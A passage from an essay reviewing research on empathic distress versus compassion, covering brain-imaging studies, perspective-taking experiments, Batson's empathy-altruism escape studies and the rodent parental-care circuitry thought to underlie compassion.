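Other researchers have compared people's answers on Davis's questionnaire with the structure of their brains, usually the volume of grey matter, the tissue that contains most neurons' cell bodies. Arioli (2025) found that people with higher distress scores differed in the right insula and amygdala (the amygdala is involved in fear and other emotions). Concern scores were associated with differences in the precuneus, on the inner surface of the brain toward the back, and in sensorimotor and inferior parietal cortex. In *Brain Structural and Functional Substrates of Personal Distress in Empathy*, Luo, Zhong and colleagues (2018) found that, among 53 students, those with higher distress scores had less grey matter in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex.

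| Source | What was compared | Distress | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | Brain activity during shared pain and compassion | Anterior insula, anterior midcingulate | Ventral striatum, medial orbitofrontal cortex |
| Ashar and colleagues | Ratings during stories with brain activity | Premotor and somatosensory cortex | Ventral striatum, medial orbitofrontal cortex |
| Arioli | Questionnaire scores with grey matter | Right insula, amygdala | Precuneus, sensorimotor and inferior parietal cortex |
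| Luo and colleagues | Questionnaire scores with grey matter | Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex | – |

Brain activity findings on concern are more consistent across the sources than findings on distress from any method. The table lists sensorimotor cortex under distress in one row and under concern in another. Some disagreement is unsurprising, since a person's usual temperament differs from what she feels at a given moment. Correlations between brain structure and questionnaire scores also tend to be unreliable in samples as small as 53.

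Even the agreement about concern rests on less evidence than it may seem to. In the figure Singer uses to compare the two networks, the map for empathy comes from a meta-analysis of many pain studies, while the map for compassion comes from one training study. Andrews-Hanna and Wager list several other training studies that found changes in different brain areas, including the amygdala and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. *Empathic concern drives costly altruism* provides better support. In this experiment, which involved no training, participants watched someone suffer pain as a result of the participants' own choices. Concern and the help that went with it were linked to the caudate, ventral tegmental area and subgenual cingulate, which are involved in reward and attachment. The insula and cingulate were also active while participants watched the pain.

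### Three meanings of "different systems"

Singer writes that compassion relies on a different neuronal circuitry and system from distress. This could mean that the two use separate brain regions, produce separate patterns of activity, or have separate causes.

The evidence for separate regions is weak. The ventral striatum and medial orbitofrontal cortex are more closely associated with compassion than with distress, but no known region responds only to distress, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex responds to both. Researchers also disagree about how to classify the insula. *Empathy in Adults with Acquired Brain Injury*, a meta-analysis, lists it among the regions for empathic concern, together with the ventral striatum and medial orbitofrontal cortex.

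The evidence better supports separate patterns of brain activity than separate brain systems. Ashar's two markers, one for care and one for distress, predicted those feelings in new people and related differently to other emotions, which would be hard to explain if the two were the same state. But different patterns can still depend on much of the same tissue, and the main evidence comes from one research group using one kind of story.

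To show that distress and compassion have separate causes, researchers would have to change one feeling and leave the other alone, which brain imaging alone cannot do. The placebo studies changed responses to pain, but the effect on ratings of another's pain could reflect less distress, less concern, or both. Training studies try to shift people from one feeling to the other.

Brain injury offers a natural but unclear test of whether distress and compassion use different brain systems. *Empathy in Adults with Acquired Brain Injury* reports that people with these injuries score 0.38 standard deviations lower on concern than healthy people, a small to medium difference. The injuries may have damaged regions that concern depends on. They could also have reduced concern indirectly, because a person may need to feel some response to another's suffering before she can feel concern about it.

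Suppose a drug made the nurse less upset by her burned patient's cries. If she stayed as tender as before, that would suggest her distress can change without her compassion changing. If she also became less tender, the drug might have removed something both feelings depend on, and a treatment meant to spare her distress would also make her care less about the patient.

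## What turns shared suffering into distress or concern

Researchers have mostly studied two factors that might determine whether an onlooker feels distress or concern. One is self-other distinction, or how well she distinguishes her own emotional state from the sufferer's. The other is emotion regulation, or how she manages a feeling once she has it.

### Imagining her pain or your own

Batson, Early and Salvarani (1997), in *Perspective-Taking*, tested whether imagining how a suffering person feels produces different emotions from imagining yourself in that person's situation. Students listened to a made-up radio interview with a young woman in serious need. The researchers told a third of them to imagine how she felt, a third to imagine how they would feel in her situation, and a third to stay objective. Students who imagined her feelings reported concern, while those who imagined themselves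 in her situation reported both concern and distress.

The students who imagined themselves in the young woman's place felt both distress and concern, although the two-pathway model suggests that a person feels one or the other.

Lamm, Batson and Decety (2007), in *The Neural Substrate of Human Empathy*, made the same comparison while participants lay in a brain scanner and watched videos of people's faces as they felt pain. According to a summary in *Acute psychosocial stress and emotion regulation skills modulate empathic reactions to pain*, concern was considerably stronger when participants focused on the other person's feelings, and distress was stronger when they imagined themselves in pain. Imagining themselves in pain also produced more activity in the amygdala, insula and midcingulate cortex (*An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*).

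Jackson, Brunet and colleagues (2005) showed participants pictures of hands and feet in painful situations. They rated the pain as more intense when they imagined it as their own, and their somatosensory cortex was more active. Ashar's marker for distress also drew on somatosensory cortex. Perhaps his distressed listeners were imagining the hardships as their own, though his study did not test this.

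Many other researchers have used instructions like Batson's, so their results can be pooled. The table covers 177 comparisons from 85 papers, nearly all of which measured concern with adjective ratings. It gives each difference in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Difference in concern |
|---|---|
| Imagining the other's feelings, against imagining oneself | 0.12 |
| Imagining the other's feelings, against staying objective | 0.68 |
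| Imagining oneself, against staying objective | 0.56 |
| No instruction, against staying objective | 0.45 |
| Imagining the other's feelings, against no instruction | 0.08 |

The difference in concern is small. The average person who imagined the other's feelings reported more concern than about 55% of those who imagined themselves in that person's place, where 50% would mean no difference. Imagining oneself in the sufferer's place therefore seems to add distress without reducing concern much.

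The last difference is too small to distinguish from zero. People who received no instruction felt about as much concern as people told to imagine the other's feelings, presumably because they were already imagining them. The large gaps in the middle of the table come mainly from the instruction to stay objective, which lowers concern. The instructions give good evidence that people can lower their concern, but little evidence that they can raise it. The pooled comparisons also leave out distress, so they can't show whether people with no instruction respond more like the students who imagined the young woman's feelings or like those who imagined their own.

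Imagining another's feelings doesn't guarantee concern either. The psychopathy study is subtitled "imagining another in pain does not evoke empathy", so its effect seems to depend on a response that some people lack. For most people, it may help in judging another's symptoms. *Comparing two types of perspective taking as strategies for detecting distress* describes research by Lobchuk and colleagues in which family members and friends caring for cancer patients gave symptom ratings closer to the patients' own when they imagined the patient's perspective. According to the same paper, however, these studies measured accuracy poorly.

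### The slug and the pom-pom

If distress comes from losing track of whose feeling is whose, any brain region that helps people tell their own feelings from others' should affect it. The leading candidate is the right supramarginal gyrus, a fold of cortex above and slightly behind the right ear. Silani, Lamm and colleagues (2013) studied it in *Right Supramarginal Gyrus Is Crucial to Overcome Emotional Egocentricity Bias*, using a task in which a person's own feeling conflicts with someone else's.

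In this task, a woman sees a picture of a slug while something slug-like touches her hand. A second picture, of a pom-pom, indicates that something soft is touching another participant. She then rates how the other participant feels. On a scale from −4 to +4, she might give +3 when her own touch is also pleasant but only +2 when it is slug-like. The one-point difference is her egocentric bias, the amount by which her own disgust lowered her estimate of the other's pleasure.

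Silani's group found in two imaging experiments that the region was more active when the two feelings conflicted. They then used magnetic pulses to dampen its activity in one group of people, and applied the same pulses to the top of the head in another. The bias was larger in the group whose region was dampened. This is better evidence than a scan alone, but the experiment had only 45 participants, and the effect was modest.

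Later attempts to influence the region gave different results. In *When differences matter*, Bukowski, Tik and colleagues, including Silani and Lamm, stimulated both sites in each of 31 women, a week apart, so that differences between groups could not explain the result. They expected stimulating the supramarginal gyrus to make the women worse at separating the two feelings, but it tended to make them better. Further analysis suggested that it helped women who scored low on a questionnaire about understanding others' feelings and hindered those who scored high. The researchers had not predicted this pattern, and 31 people are too few to establish it.

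Weigand, Trilla and colleagues (*How Much of Me Do I See in Other Minds?*, 2021) tried to boost the region's activity with a weak electric current. Of 47 adults, 24 received the current and 23 a sham version. All of them imagined situations such as a skydive, which thrills some people and terrifies others, and then judged how happy or fearful another person's face looked. The researchers expected the current to reduce emotional bias but not to affect a separate test of whether people remember what someone else can see. Instead, they found a significant effect on that test and no conclusive general effect on emotional bias. Their sample gave them only a 70% chance of detecting an effect of the size they expected, so the emotional result doesn't rule out a role for the region, though it makes the 2013 finding look less secure.

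Age comparisons offer some indirect support. Children show a stronger egocentric bias than adults and less activity in the supramarginal gyrus. The University of Vienna's *New paper on human emotional egocentricity published in Neurobiology of Aging* describes research by Riva and colleagues (2022) in which older adults showed more bias than young adults and adolescents. Connections between the supramarginal gyrus and somatosensory areas partly accounted for the difference, and the researchers concluded that these connections matter more than how active the gyrus is.

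The larger problem is that the egocentric bias runs in the wrong direction to explain empathic distress. In the slug task, a person's own feeling distorts her judgement of someone else's, whereas in empathic distress someone else's suffering takes over the onlooker's own state. Bukowski's group also measured the reverse effect, called the altercentric bias, by asking the women to rate their own touch. If a woman rates the slug as less unpleasant because another participant has the pom-pom, the other person's feeling has affected her own. Bukowski and colleagues cite two large reanalyses in which both biases reflected a single underlying ability, which would make the 2013 result relevant to distress after all. Even so, a slug on the hand is only a mild irritation, so no result from this task can show that people with a large bias are the ones who become distressed at a bedside.

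Singer's claim that blurred self-other boundaries turn empathy into distress rests mainly on inference. Researchers find that imagining oneself in another's place increases distress, or that distressed people use words about themselves, and conclude that the boundary has blurred. But a student who imagines losing her own parents may be distressed just because the thought is frightening. A direct test would measure altercentric bias and distress in the same people and check whether raising one raises the other.

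The supramarginal gyrus also responds when a person in a neutral state watches someone in pain, although it should then have little to correct. Bukowski and colleagues point out that the region is often active together with the insula and midcingulate, which Singer links to shared pain, and conclude that its role is still unclear.

The rest of the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, lies just behind it. Preckel and colleagues hold that sharing feelings and theory of mind both require separating self from other, but that each involves different parts of this area. Singer notes that researchers still disagree about whether the junction is specialised for working out what other people believe, separates self from other in general, serves attention, or combines information from the senses. Activity there therefore doesn't reliably show that an onlooker is keeping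 someone else's pain apart from her own.

### How strong the feeling gets

In Eisenberg's account, sharing another person's feeling leads to sympathy when the feeling is manageable and to distress when it is overwhelming. A nurse who feels nothing when her patient cries out has no reason to be concerned, so sympathy should rise with arousal, level off, and then fall as the arousal becomes too much. If she is good at regulating her emotions, she can take in more of the patient's pain before it overwhelms her, so her sympathy starts to fall at a higher level of arousal.

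This kind of curve is easy to miss. Suppose that as arousal goes from 1 to 5, sympathy scores are 1, 3, 4, 3 and 1. The ordinary correlation is zero, although arousal determines sympathy completely. A researcher who looked only at the lower three levels would find that sympathy rises with arousal, and one who looked only at the upper three would find that it falls. Ethics committees do not let psychologists expose students to anything as distressing as a burns unit, so laboratory studies probably cover mostly the rising part of the curve.

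The best evidence for Eisenberg's view comes from her own group's studies of self-regulation in children, described in her 2000 review. Children who regulated themselves poorly showed little sympathy, however intense their emotions generally were. Among children who regulated themselves better, sympathy increased with emotional intensity. This supports the idea that people need some control over a strong feeling before it can become concern. It doesn't show that sympathy declines when emotion becomes too strong, because the well-regulated children with the strongest emotions were the most sympathetic. The finding is also a correlation, and affectionate parents could make a child both better regulated and more sympathetic.

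Physical measures alone can't show whether high arousal turns shared suffering into distress. Eisenberg's group interpreted high skin conductance as distress partly because the theory links high arousal to distress, so using it as evidence for that link would be circular. Facial expressions and later behaviour would be better tests, since a person can be highly aroused and still look concerned.

In the pooled experiments, imagining oneself in a sufferer's place increased distress but lowered concern by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. This counts against a simple curve, because we would expect a bigger drop if distress displaced concern. However, a radio interview may be too mild to reach the falling part of the curve.

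Studies of people's general tendencies are also a weak guide to how they respond at a bedside. *Empathic concern and personal distress depend on situational but not dispositional factors* reviews earlier work in which people's usual concern correlated at between .26 and .35 with the concern they felt at a particular story or film. For distress, it gives only one correlation, .24. A correlation of .35 accounts for about 12% of the variation, and one of .24 for about 6%. How well someone usually regulates her emotions may therefore be a poor predictor of whether a particular patient will overwhelm her.

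### What calming down does to concern

If too much feeling causes distress, a natural remedy is to feel less. *Empathy is not so perfect!* argues that people who can process difficult emotions without being overwhelmed are less likely to become distressed. But there are several ways to manage a feeling, and they should have different effects on concern. Before she lifts the gauze, the nurse could try any of four:

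- Reappraisal changes how she interprets the situation. She tells herself that the pain is brief and that a clean dressing will prevent an infection.
- Suppression hides the signs of the feeling. She keeps her face still and her voice level.
- Distancing makes the situation seem further away. She thinks of the arm as a wound to clean and looks at it as an outsider would.
- Generating warmth adds a second feeling to the first. She deliberately thinks of the patient with affection while the patient cries out.

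Suppression is the least promising way for a nurse to turn distress into concern, because it works on her face and voice. The patient sees a calm nurse, but the nurse may want to leave the room as much as before.

Reappraisal is harder to judge because it can have two targets. The nurse can reinterpret her own reaction ("I can bear this, and it will pass") or the patient's situation ("it doesn't hurt that much"). Either would calm her, but the second would also remove her reason to ask the doctor for stronger pain relief. In a 2007 brain-imaging study, Lamm and his co-authors concluded that self-other differentiation and how people appraise suffering seem to determine whether they feel concern or distress, but the study doesn't establish which kind of appraisal helps the patient.

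Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety's work suggests that people sometimes need to regulate their point of view. They found that a network for controlling attention was involved in empathising, and concluded that people have to hold back their own perspective to understand someone else's. A nurse with a high pain threshold, for instance, may have to set aside how a patient's dressing would feel to her. Doing so needn't make her feel any less.

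Distancing has the most evidence, since the instruction to stay objective is a form of it. That instruction lowers concern by 0.45 standard deviations compared with no instruction, but doesn't eliminate it. In one preregistered experiment, people told to stay objective rated their concern at 5.07 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.67 for people given no instruction. To judge whether distancing is worthwhile, we would also need to know how far their distress fell. A nurse might do well to distance herself a little if that lowered her distress by two points and her concern by only 0.6, but if both fell equally, she would just be caring less.

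Distancing can also change what people want for a sufferer. In an experiment with about 220 participants in *Empathy affects tradeoffs between life's quality and duration*, those who took a suffering victim's perspective reported more empathic emotion than those who imagined the events from afar (5.15 against 4.79), but were less inclined to save the victim's life (3.90 against 4.51). The paper's explanation is that empathy makes people want to end suffering more than they want to prolong life. A single score for empathic emotion can't show whether the closer group felt more concern, more distress or both. A doctor who steps back might decide differently from one who doesn't, and it isn't obvious which would serve the patient better.

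People may also calm themselves to avoid caring, for example when there are too many victims to help. Cialdini and his colleagues argue in *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping* that people make sacrifices to help a sufferer because they feel at one with that person. If so, distinguishing more sharply between self and other could reduce helping as well as distress.

Generating warmth avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on feeling less. Singer reports that people felt worse watching others suffer after they had trained in empathy. When the same people then trained in compassion, their positive feelings rose and their negative feelings fell back to where they had started. If compassion is a separate response to suffering, as in her revised model, the nurse could feel tenderly toward her patient while her stomach was still unsettled.

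## Experiments on who helps when leaving is easy

Because distressed people and compassionate people may give the same help, Batson changed how easily people could leave and looked at who still helped.

Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, explain the reasoning with an example about two colleagues. Suzie loves music, Frank has money, and one morning she is unusually attentive to him. Frank can't tell whether she likes him or hopes he will take her to a concert. At lunch her father sends her two tickets. If she then invites John instead of Frank, Frank can conclude that she was after the concert. An act that serves two goals doesn't show which one a person is after, but their behaviour may show it once they can reach one goal without the other.

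### What each motive predicts

Batson and Shaw define altruism as a motivational state whose ultimate goal is to increase another person's welfare, and egoism as one whose ultimate goal is to increase one's own. An ultimate goal is something a person wants for its own sake. The size of the helper's sacrifice doesn't determine whether an act is altruistic. A hug that requires no sacrifice can be altruistic, while a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to escape shame is acting egoistically. Enjoying having helped doesn't make the help egoistic, as long as the enjoyment was not the ultimate goal.

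Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis is that concern for someone in need, which he calls "empathy," produces altruistic motivation. The main rival explanation is that people find it unpleasant to see someone suffer and help in order to stop feeling that way.

Someone who wants to relieve her own distress can help, let someone else help, or leave. Someone who wants to relieve the sufferer's distress has only the first two options, because leaving doesn't help the sufferer. Both will look for the easiest way to reach their goal, so when leaving is easy, the person who wants to relieve her own distress should leave.

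| | Leaving is easy | Leaving is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Little concern | Both theories predict little helping | Both theories predict much helping |
| Much concern | Little helping if people want relief for themselves, much helping if they want it for the sufferer | Both theories predict much helping |

The theories disagree only about people who feel concern and can easily leave.

### Elaine and Carol

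Batson, Duncan and colleagues ran the best-known version in 1981. In the first of two experiments, 44 women watched a student called Elaine receive electric shocks on what they believed was live television. Elaine was an accomplice, and the footage was recorded. She reacted badly to the shocks, and the experimenter asked each woman whether she would take Elaine's place. For some women, leaving was easy, because they knew they would see no more shocks if they refused. The others expected to watch eight more, according to Themantic Education's *Key Theory & Studies*. To vary concern, the researchers led some women to believe that Elaine's values and interests were much like their own, and led others to believe that Elaine's were very different.

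Because similarity might affect more than concern, the second experiment used a placebo. The researchers told 48 women that the pill would have a side effect, either uneasiness or a feeling of warmth and sensitivity. A woman who attributes her uneasiness to the pill is likely to interpret the rest of her reaction to Elaine as concern, while one who attributes her warmth to it is likely to think she is mostly distressed.

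Toi and Batson (1982) replaced the shocks with a radio interview. The 84 women in the study heard about Carol, a student who had broken both legs in a car accident and fallen behind in her psychology course. They learned that they could help her by going over their lecture notes with her. Half listened while imagining how Carol felt, and the other half tried to stay objective. Some believed Carol would be studying at home, so they would never have to meet her, while others believed she was about to join their class.

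The percentages are the women who agreed to help.

| Experiment | Women per cell | Low concern, leaving easy | Low concern, leaving difficult | High concern, leaving easy | High concern, leaving difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaine, varying similarity | 11 | 18% | 64% | 91% | 82% |
| Elaine, with the pill | 12 | 33% | 75% | 83% | 58% |
| Carol | 21 | 33% | 76% | 71% | 81% |

In all three experiments, women with little concern helped much less when they could easily leave. Women with more concern mostly helped whether they could leave or not, as Batson's hypothesis predicts. The one odd result is from the pill experiment, where 58% of the concerned women who had to keep watching helped, a lower share than among those who could leave. Neither theory explains this difference, and with 12 women in the group it may be chance.

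The small groups affect other results too. The 18% figure, for example, is 2 women out of 11. The altruism claim also depends on easy escape having little or no effect on concerned people, which is hard to establish with few participants. In the Carol experiment, women who had imagined her feelings helped 10 percentage points less often when leaving was easy, but by a rough calculation the true difference could plausibly be anything from 35 points less to 16 points more. Helping fell by 33 points more among the objective women, with a margin of error of about 37 points, so the Carol data alone don't quite show that concern made escape matter less. The first Elaine experiment does show this, but narrowly, with a corresponding difference of 55 points, give or take 46.

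Batson and Shaw report that more than half a dozen experiments with this design gave the predicted pattern. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the experiments they cite all come from Batson's own group, so they aren't an independent check.

The Carol experiment also differs from the others in what the women were escaping. Women who refused to help would not have had to watch her suffer again, but some would have had to sit in class with her after turning her down. That is embarrassing even for someone who felt nothing during the interview. The increase from 33% to 76% among the objective women may therefore be due more to shame than to empathic distress.

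### When people report distress

Studies that asked people what they felt give better evidence on distress, because people with low concern aren't necessarily distressed. Batson and colleagues (1983) sorted students by whether they reported mainly distress or mainly concern, then counted how many shocks they agreed to take for Elaine, or for a man called Charlie. In the paper's second study, as described by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, concern led to more helping than distress when leaving was easy, but distressed participants were more likely to help when they knew they would have to watch all the shocks. A supervisor who saw distressed people only in situations they couldn't leave might therefore think them the most helpful people on the ward.

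In the third study of the 1983 paper, the researchers made the shocks sound more painful, and people who reported mainly concern also tended to refuse to help if they could leave. Batson could still call their concern altruistic, since on his account people weigh an altruistic goal against the burden of pursuing it, and a strong wish to avoid pain can outweigh that goal. But easy escape doesn't reliably distinguish the two motives when helping demands a lot, because someone who leaves may have been distressed, or may have cared but not enough to accept the pain.

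Batson, Fultz and Schoenrade reviewed this evidence in *Distress and empathy* (1987). They concluded that distress motivates people to reduce their own arousal and that concern does not, and suggested that concern may instead produce an altruistic motive. Batson and Shaw wrote that easy escape reduces helping only among people in whom distress predominates over concern. By this criterion, a nurse whose stomach tightens while she feels tenderly toward her patient would count as concerned if her tenderness were slightly stronger than her distress.

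### Guilt, praise and shared joy

Participants who leave the room no longer have to watch Elaine being shocked, but they can still feel guilty about not helping. Concerned people might therefore help because they would feel especially guilty if they didn't, or especially proud if they did. Batson's group spent much of the 1980s testing such explanations, and Batson and Shaw describe the results.

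Fultz and colleagues (1986) tested whether concerned people help because they are afraid of looking selfish. They gave women a chance to spend time with a lonely young woman. Some believed that she and the experimenter would know if they refused, while others believed that nobody would know. In both studies, women who felt more concern helped more even when nobody would know.

Private guilt is harder to rule out, because people can still feel guilty after they leave. Batson and colleagues (1988) gave people excuses not to help. In one study, the sign-up form showed that either five or two of the seven people already asked had agreed to help. If people help to avoid guilt, they should help less when most others have refused. This was true of people who felt little concern, but not of those who felt a lot.

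In another study, volunteers had to pass a test before they could take shocks in a stranger's place. Some believed that most students passed the test, and others that most failed. A volunteer who mainly wanted a clear conscience could offer to help, make little effort on the hard test and fail without being blamed. People with little concern for the stranger did worse when they believed the test was hard, but people with much concern did better, which is difficult to explain if they only wanted an excuse.

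To test whether pride motivates helping, the researchers unexpectedly told some participants that they would not be able to help after all. If the reward for concerned people comes from being the helper, this news should have disappointed them even when the shocks had been cancelled. But their mood improved whenever the victim was safe, no matter who or what had spared her the shocks.

That result does not rule out a subtler reward. Smith, Keating and Stotland suggested in 1989 that concerned people help in order to share the sufferer's joy at being relieved. Such people would be just as happy if someone else helped, but would have no reason to help if they would never learn the outcome. The researchers therefore told some participants that they would hear how their help had turned out, and others that they would not. In the original groups, concern went with more helping in both conditions,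 which contradicted their theory. However, a check showed that their attempt to vary concern had failed, so they regrouped participants by subtracting reported distress from reported concern. Concern then made no difference among those who expected to hear nothing.

Batson and Shaw doubt that the subtracted score was valid in that procedure, although Batson's own studies had also classified people by which feeling was stronger. They conclude that the theory needed more testing. Batson's group then told people who had heard from a needy person that this person had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of being much better by the next time, and let them choose between hearing from the same person again and hearing from someone else. If concerned people want to share the needy person's joy, they should become keener to listen as the chance of improvement rises. In two experiments, concerned people were keener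 than others to hear from the person again, but their interest didn't rise steadily with the chance of improvement.

### Sadness

Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed in 1987 that concern makes people sad and that helping cheers them up. Leaving would not remove the sadness, so people would help even when escape was easy. The Elaine and Carol results fit this explanation as well as they fit altruism.

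Their most inventive test used a pill that supposedly froze a person's mood for a while. If people help to feel better, they have no reason to help when they believe their mood can't change, and participants who took the pill did help less. Batson and Shaw reply that the experiments distracted people from the victim. Someone thinking about an odd drug may feel less concern for the victim, and would then help less under either theory.

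A better test is to promise people something that will cheer them up whether they help or not. If Cialdini's sadness explanation is right, the promise should remove the extra helping that comes with concern. Schaller and Cialdini tried this in 1988 and claimed support for it, though they admitted the evidence was weak. The amount of help people offered tended to fit their prediction, but the result was statistically reliable only in an uncorrected post hoc analysis that took account of the time of semester. The proportion of people who helped fitted Batson's hypothesis at least as well as theirs. Batson's group used much the same design in two experiments in 1989, and concerned people helped even when they expected a mood boost anyway. A group led by David Schroeder had also failed to find support for the sadness explanation.

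Batson and Shaw are on one side of this dispute, and they concede that "of course we may be the ones who are wrong." But the sadness explanation predicts that concerned people will stop helping if they have something pleasant to look forward to. Batson and Shaw say that only the explanation's proponents have found this, using methods that had other problems.

### Oneness

Ten years later, Cialdini's group offered the oneness explanation, which is harder to test. The group asked students to imagine people they knew, from near-strangers to close relatives, in trouble such as being evicted, and to say how much they would do for them. Concern predicted how much help the students offered, but not after the researchers controlled for how much "oneness" the students felt with the person.

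The students described what they would do but didn't have to do it. They also compared strangers with relatives, so closeness varied a great deal, and closeness affects what people owe each other as well as what they feel. In Batson's reply the same year, students had a real chance to help a stranger, whom the researchers described as attending either the students' own university or a rival one. Concern increased helping in both cases, and measures of merging with the stranger didn't explain the increase.

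Part of the disagreement is about words. Batson's definitions assume that people see themselves and others as distinct. If a mother makes no distinction between her child's welfare and her own, it's unclear what it would mean to ask which one she ultimately wants. But few people fail to distinguish their own welfare from that of a stranger on a tape.

### Later tests

In 2018 William McAuliffe and colleagues ran a large preregistered experiment online, with a victim like those in Batson's studies. Participants could send the victim a supportive message. Concern predicted how good the support was, while self-focused emotions and a sense of overlap with the victim did not. This result, from a much larger sample than Batson's own, supports his explanation over those based on distress and oneness. It doesn't test his hypothesis about escape, though, because anyone online can leave by closing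 the page, and people upset enough to do so would have left no message to measure.

*Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and colleagues, 2020) also changes how the earlier experiments can be interpreted. It pools the research on instructions to empathize or stay detached, and finds that they lower concern more reliably than they raise it. McCullough, a co-author of that review, explains in *Empathy* (2019) that without an uninstructed group nobody could tell which instruction had changed people's feelings. The Carol experiment had no such group, and its "high-concern" women were probably responding much as anyone would, while its "low-concern" women were holding back. The experiment therefore gives better evidence for detachment making people readier to leave than for extra effort at empathy making them stay.

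McAuliffe's review compared nine statistical methods that make different assumptions about unpublished null results, and most of them left its conclusions unchanged. But the review covers how instructions affect concern. Even if that effect is reliable, researchers would still have to show that the concern leads people to help.

Separate research on charitable giving covers that second step, at least as a correlation. Across 124 papers with nearly 75,000 participants, empathy modestly predicted giving, with a correlation of .25, accounting for about 6% of the variation. People's beliefs about how effective their gift would be had a stronger correlation with giving, at .34. Law and colleagues (2026) compared 119 effective altruists, who try to make their donations do as much good as possible, with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 members of the general population. The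 effective altruists tended to be stronger in reasoning and the organ donors in empathy, but each ability separately predicted more altruism on questionnaires and laboratory tasks. The study did not change anyone's empathy, so the organ donors may differ from other people in ways it didn't measure.

Even when an experiment does change people's feelings, other feelings can have the same effect on helping. Farrelly and Bennett, in *Empathy leads to increased online charitable behaviour when time is the currency*, used a website where visitors earn rice for charity by spending time on a task. Making participants feel empathy increased the time they spent, but so did making them angry. Helping more after an emotional story is therefore weak evidence of compassion unless the experiment also tests another strong emotion.

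Batson's design has not always produced the expected result with children. In one test, children who scored high on general empathy offered significantly more help than those who scored low, but children who felt more for the particular person in need did not help more. If concern for a victim is what makes people stay, we would expect the opposite. Children may not yet act on their feelings as students do, or their scores may have been unreliable.

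In *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation or concern about social evaluation?*, McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024) directly replicated Fultz's experiment on the fear of looking selfish. They asked whether empathy causes helping at all, and whether genuine concern or self-interest is behind it. They still treated both questions as open almost forty years after the original experiment, which is a reason not to treat the 1980s results as settled.

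### Whether the motive is altruistic

The finding that concerned people tend to help is better supported than either of the claims Batson attached to it. It appears in his experiments, in a large internet sample and in the research on donations. The evidence that distressed people leave when they can is weaker, because it depends heavily on small groups of students in the 1980s and some of the people who left may have felt little emotion of any kind.

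Batson argues by elimination that the motive is altruistic. He and Shaw compare this to Sherlock Holmes's rule that whatever remains after ruling out the impossible must be true. The argument works only if every possible selfish motive has been considered, and a defender of egoism can always propose another. Each experiment also removes only one selfish motive. People who couldn't escape their guilt might help because of guilt, and people with a good excuse might help because they were sad. To rule this out, an experiment would have to remove every selfish motive at once, which nobody could do convincingly in a laboratory.

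Egoism used to have the advantage of simplicity, since one kind of motive seemed enough to explain everything. It loses that advantage if it needs guilt to explain one result, sadness another and a sense of oneness a third. Batson and Shaw add that if even a few cases of helping turn out to be altruistic, there is no reason to assume that all the ambiguous ones are selfish. The evidence makes it more likely than not that concern produces some motivation to help others for their own sake, but it doesn't show how much everyday helping comes from that motivation.

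Whether a nurse stays with a patient may depend less on whether her deepest motive is altruistic than on whether leaving would satisfy her. If she feels concern, leaving doesn't get her what she wants, but she can stop feeling concerned. Batson and Shaw point out that a person who finds that helping demands too much may deny that the sufferer needs help, think worse of the sufferer, or stop taking the sufferer's point of view. None of this relieves the patient's pain. But a nurse who persuades herself that her patient is exaggerating may stop wanting to help, and then she can leave as easily as someone who was never concerned.

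## The caregiving and reward systems behind compassion

Batson's experiments suggest that a concerned person wants the sufferer to be better off, but they don't explain where that motive comes from. One hypothesis is that it comes from parental care. Newborn mammals die unless an adult feeds, warms and protects them, so natural selection has favoured adults who approach a crying infant. If compassion uses the same system as parental care, the burned patient affects the nurse partly as a crying infant would.

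Jennifer Goetz, Dacher Keltner and Emiliana Simon-Thomas argued in 2010 that compassion is a distinct emotion. They gave three reasons why natural selection might have favoured it: it protects vulnerable young, makes a person more attractive as a mate, and helps unrelated people cooperate. Stephanie Preston's offspring-care model (2013) proposes a mechanism for the first. According to *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations*, Preston based the model on how rats, mice and monkeys retrieve their young, and extended it to how people help each other. The circuits for retrieval can also make animals protect young that aren't their own, so in humans they might move someone to enter a burning building for a stranger. The model predicts that people respond most strongly to victims who resemble infants in being helpless, visibly distressed and in immediate need.

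### From a pup's cry to its mother's care

Biologists understand the parenting circuit best in mice and rats. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) reviews several decades of this research. Simplified, the circuit works in four steps.

1. The mother hears the pup's ultrasonic calls and smells it, and at close range she also uses touch. Losing one sense makes little difference to her, but losing two or more makes a large one.
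2. These signals reach the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, which puts her into a state that favours caring for the pup.
3. The preoptic area activates the ventral tegmental area in the midbrain. Dopamine cells there release dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the ventral striatum, and this makes the pup attractive to her.
4. Other preoptic cells send signals to the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that helps produce the movements of grooming and retrieving.

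The evidence for the second step is strong. Female rats with damage to the preoptic area stop retrieving pups, grooming them and building nests, although they can still move and perceive normally. Studies in mice, marmosets and sheep have given similar results. Conversely, according to Scientific American, when Catherine Dulac's laboratory activated preoptic cells containing the signalling molecule galanin in virgin male mice, which normally kill pups, the males groomed the pups instead. Steven Byrnes proposes a circuit for social reward that is also in the hypothalamus.

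The third step matters most for whether care is rewarding. Temporarily inactivating the ventral tegmental area in rats that have just given birth disrupts how they care for their pups, as does blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens. *A prolactin-receptive neural circuit drives maternal interactions with pups in mice* (2026) identifies a connection from the preoptic area to the ventral tegmental area through cells that respond to prolactin, a hormone that supports milk production.

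Dopamine also seems to help animals learn to care for young. In virgin female mice, dopamine cells are most active when the mouse touches a pup, and their activity falls as she gets better at retrieving pups. When researchers inhibited these cells at the moment of contact, the mice were worse at retrieving pups afterwards.

### How the same animal can neglect or attack a pup

A mouse may care for pups at one time in its life and avoid or attack them at another. Jamieson and Kohl describe two groups of cells that help control this switch. One, in the preoptic area, promotes care, and the other, in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis (a region closely connected to the amygdala), promotes attack. Each group inhibits the other, so a small shift in favour of one can grow into a large change in behaviour. The animal's reproductive state helps determine which group dominates.

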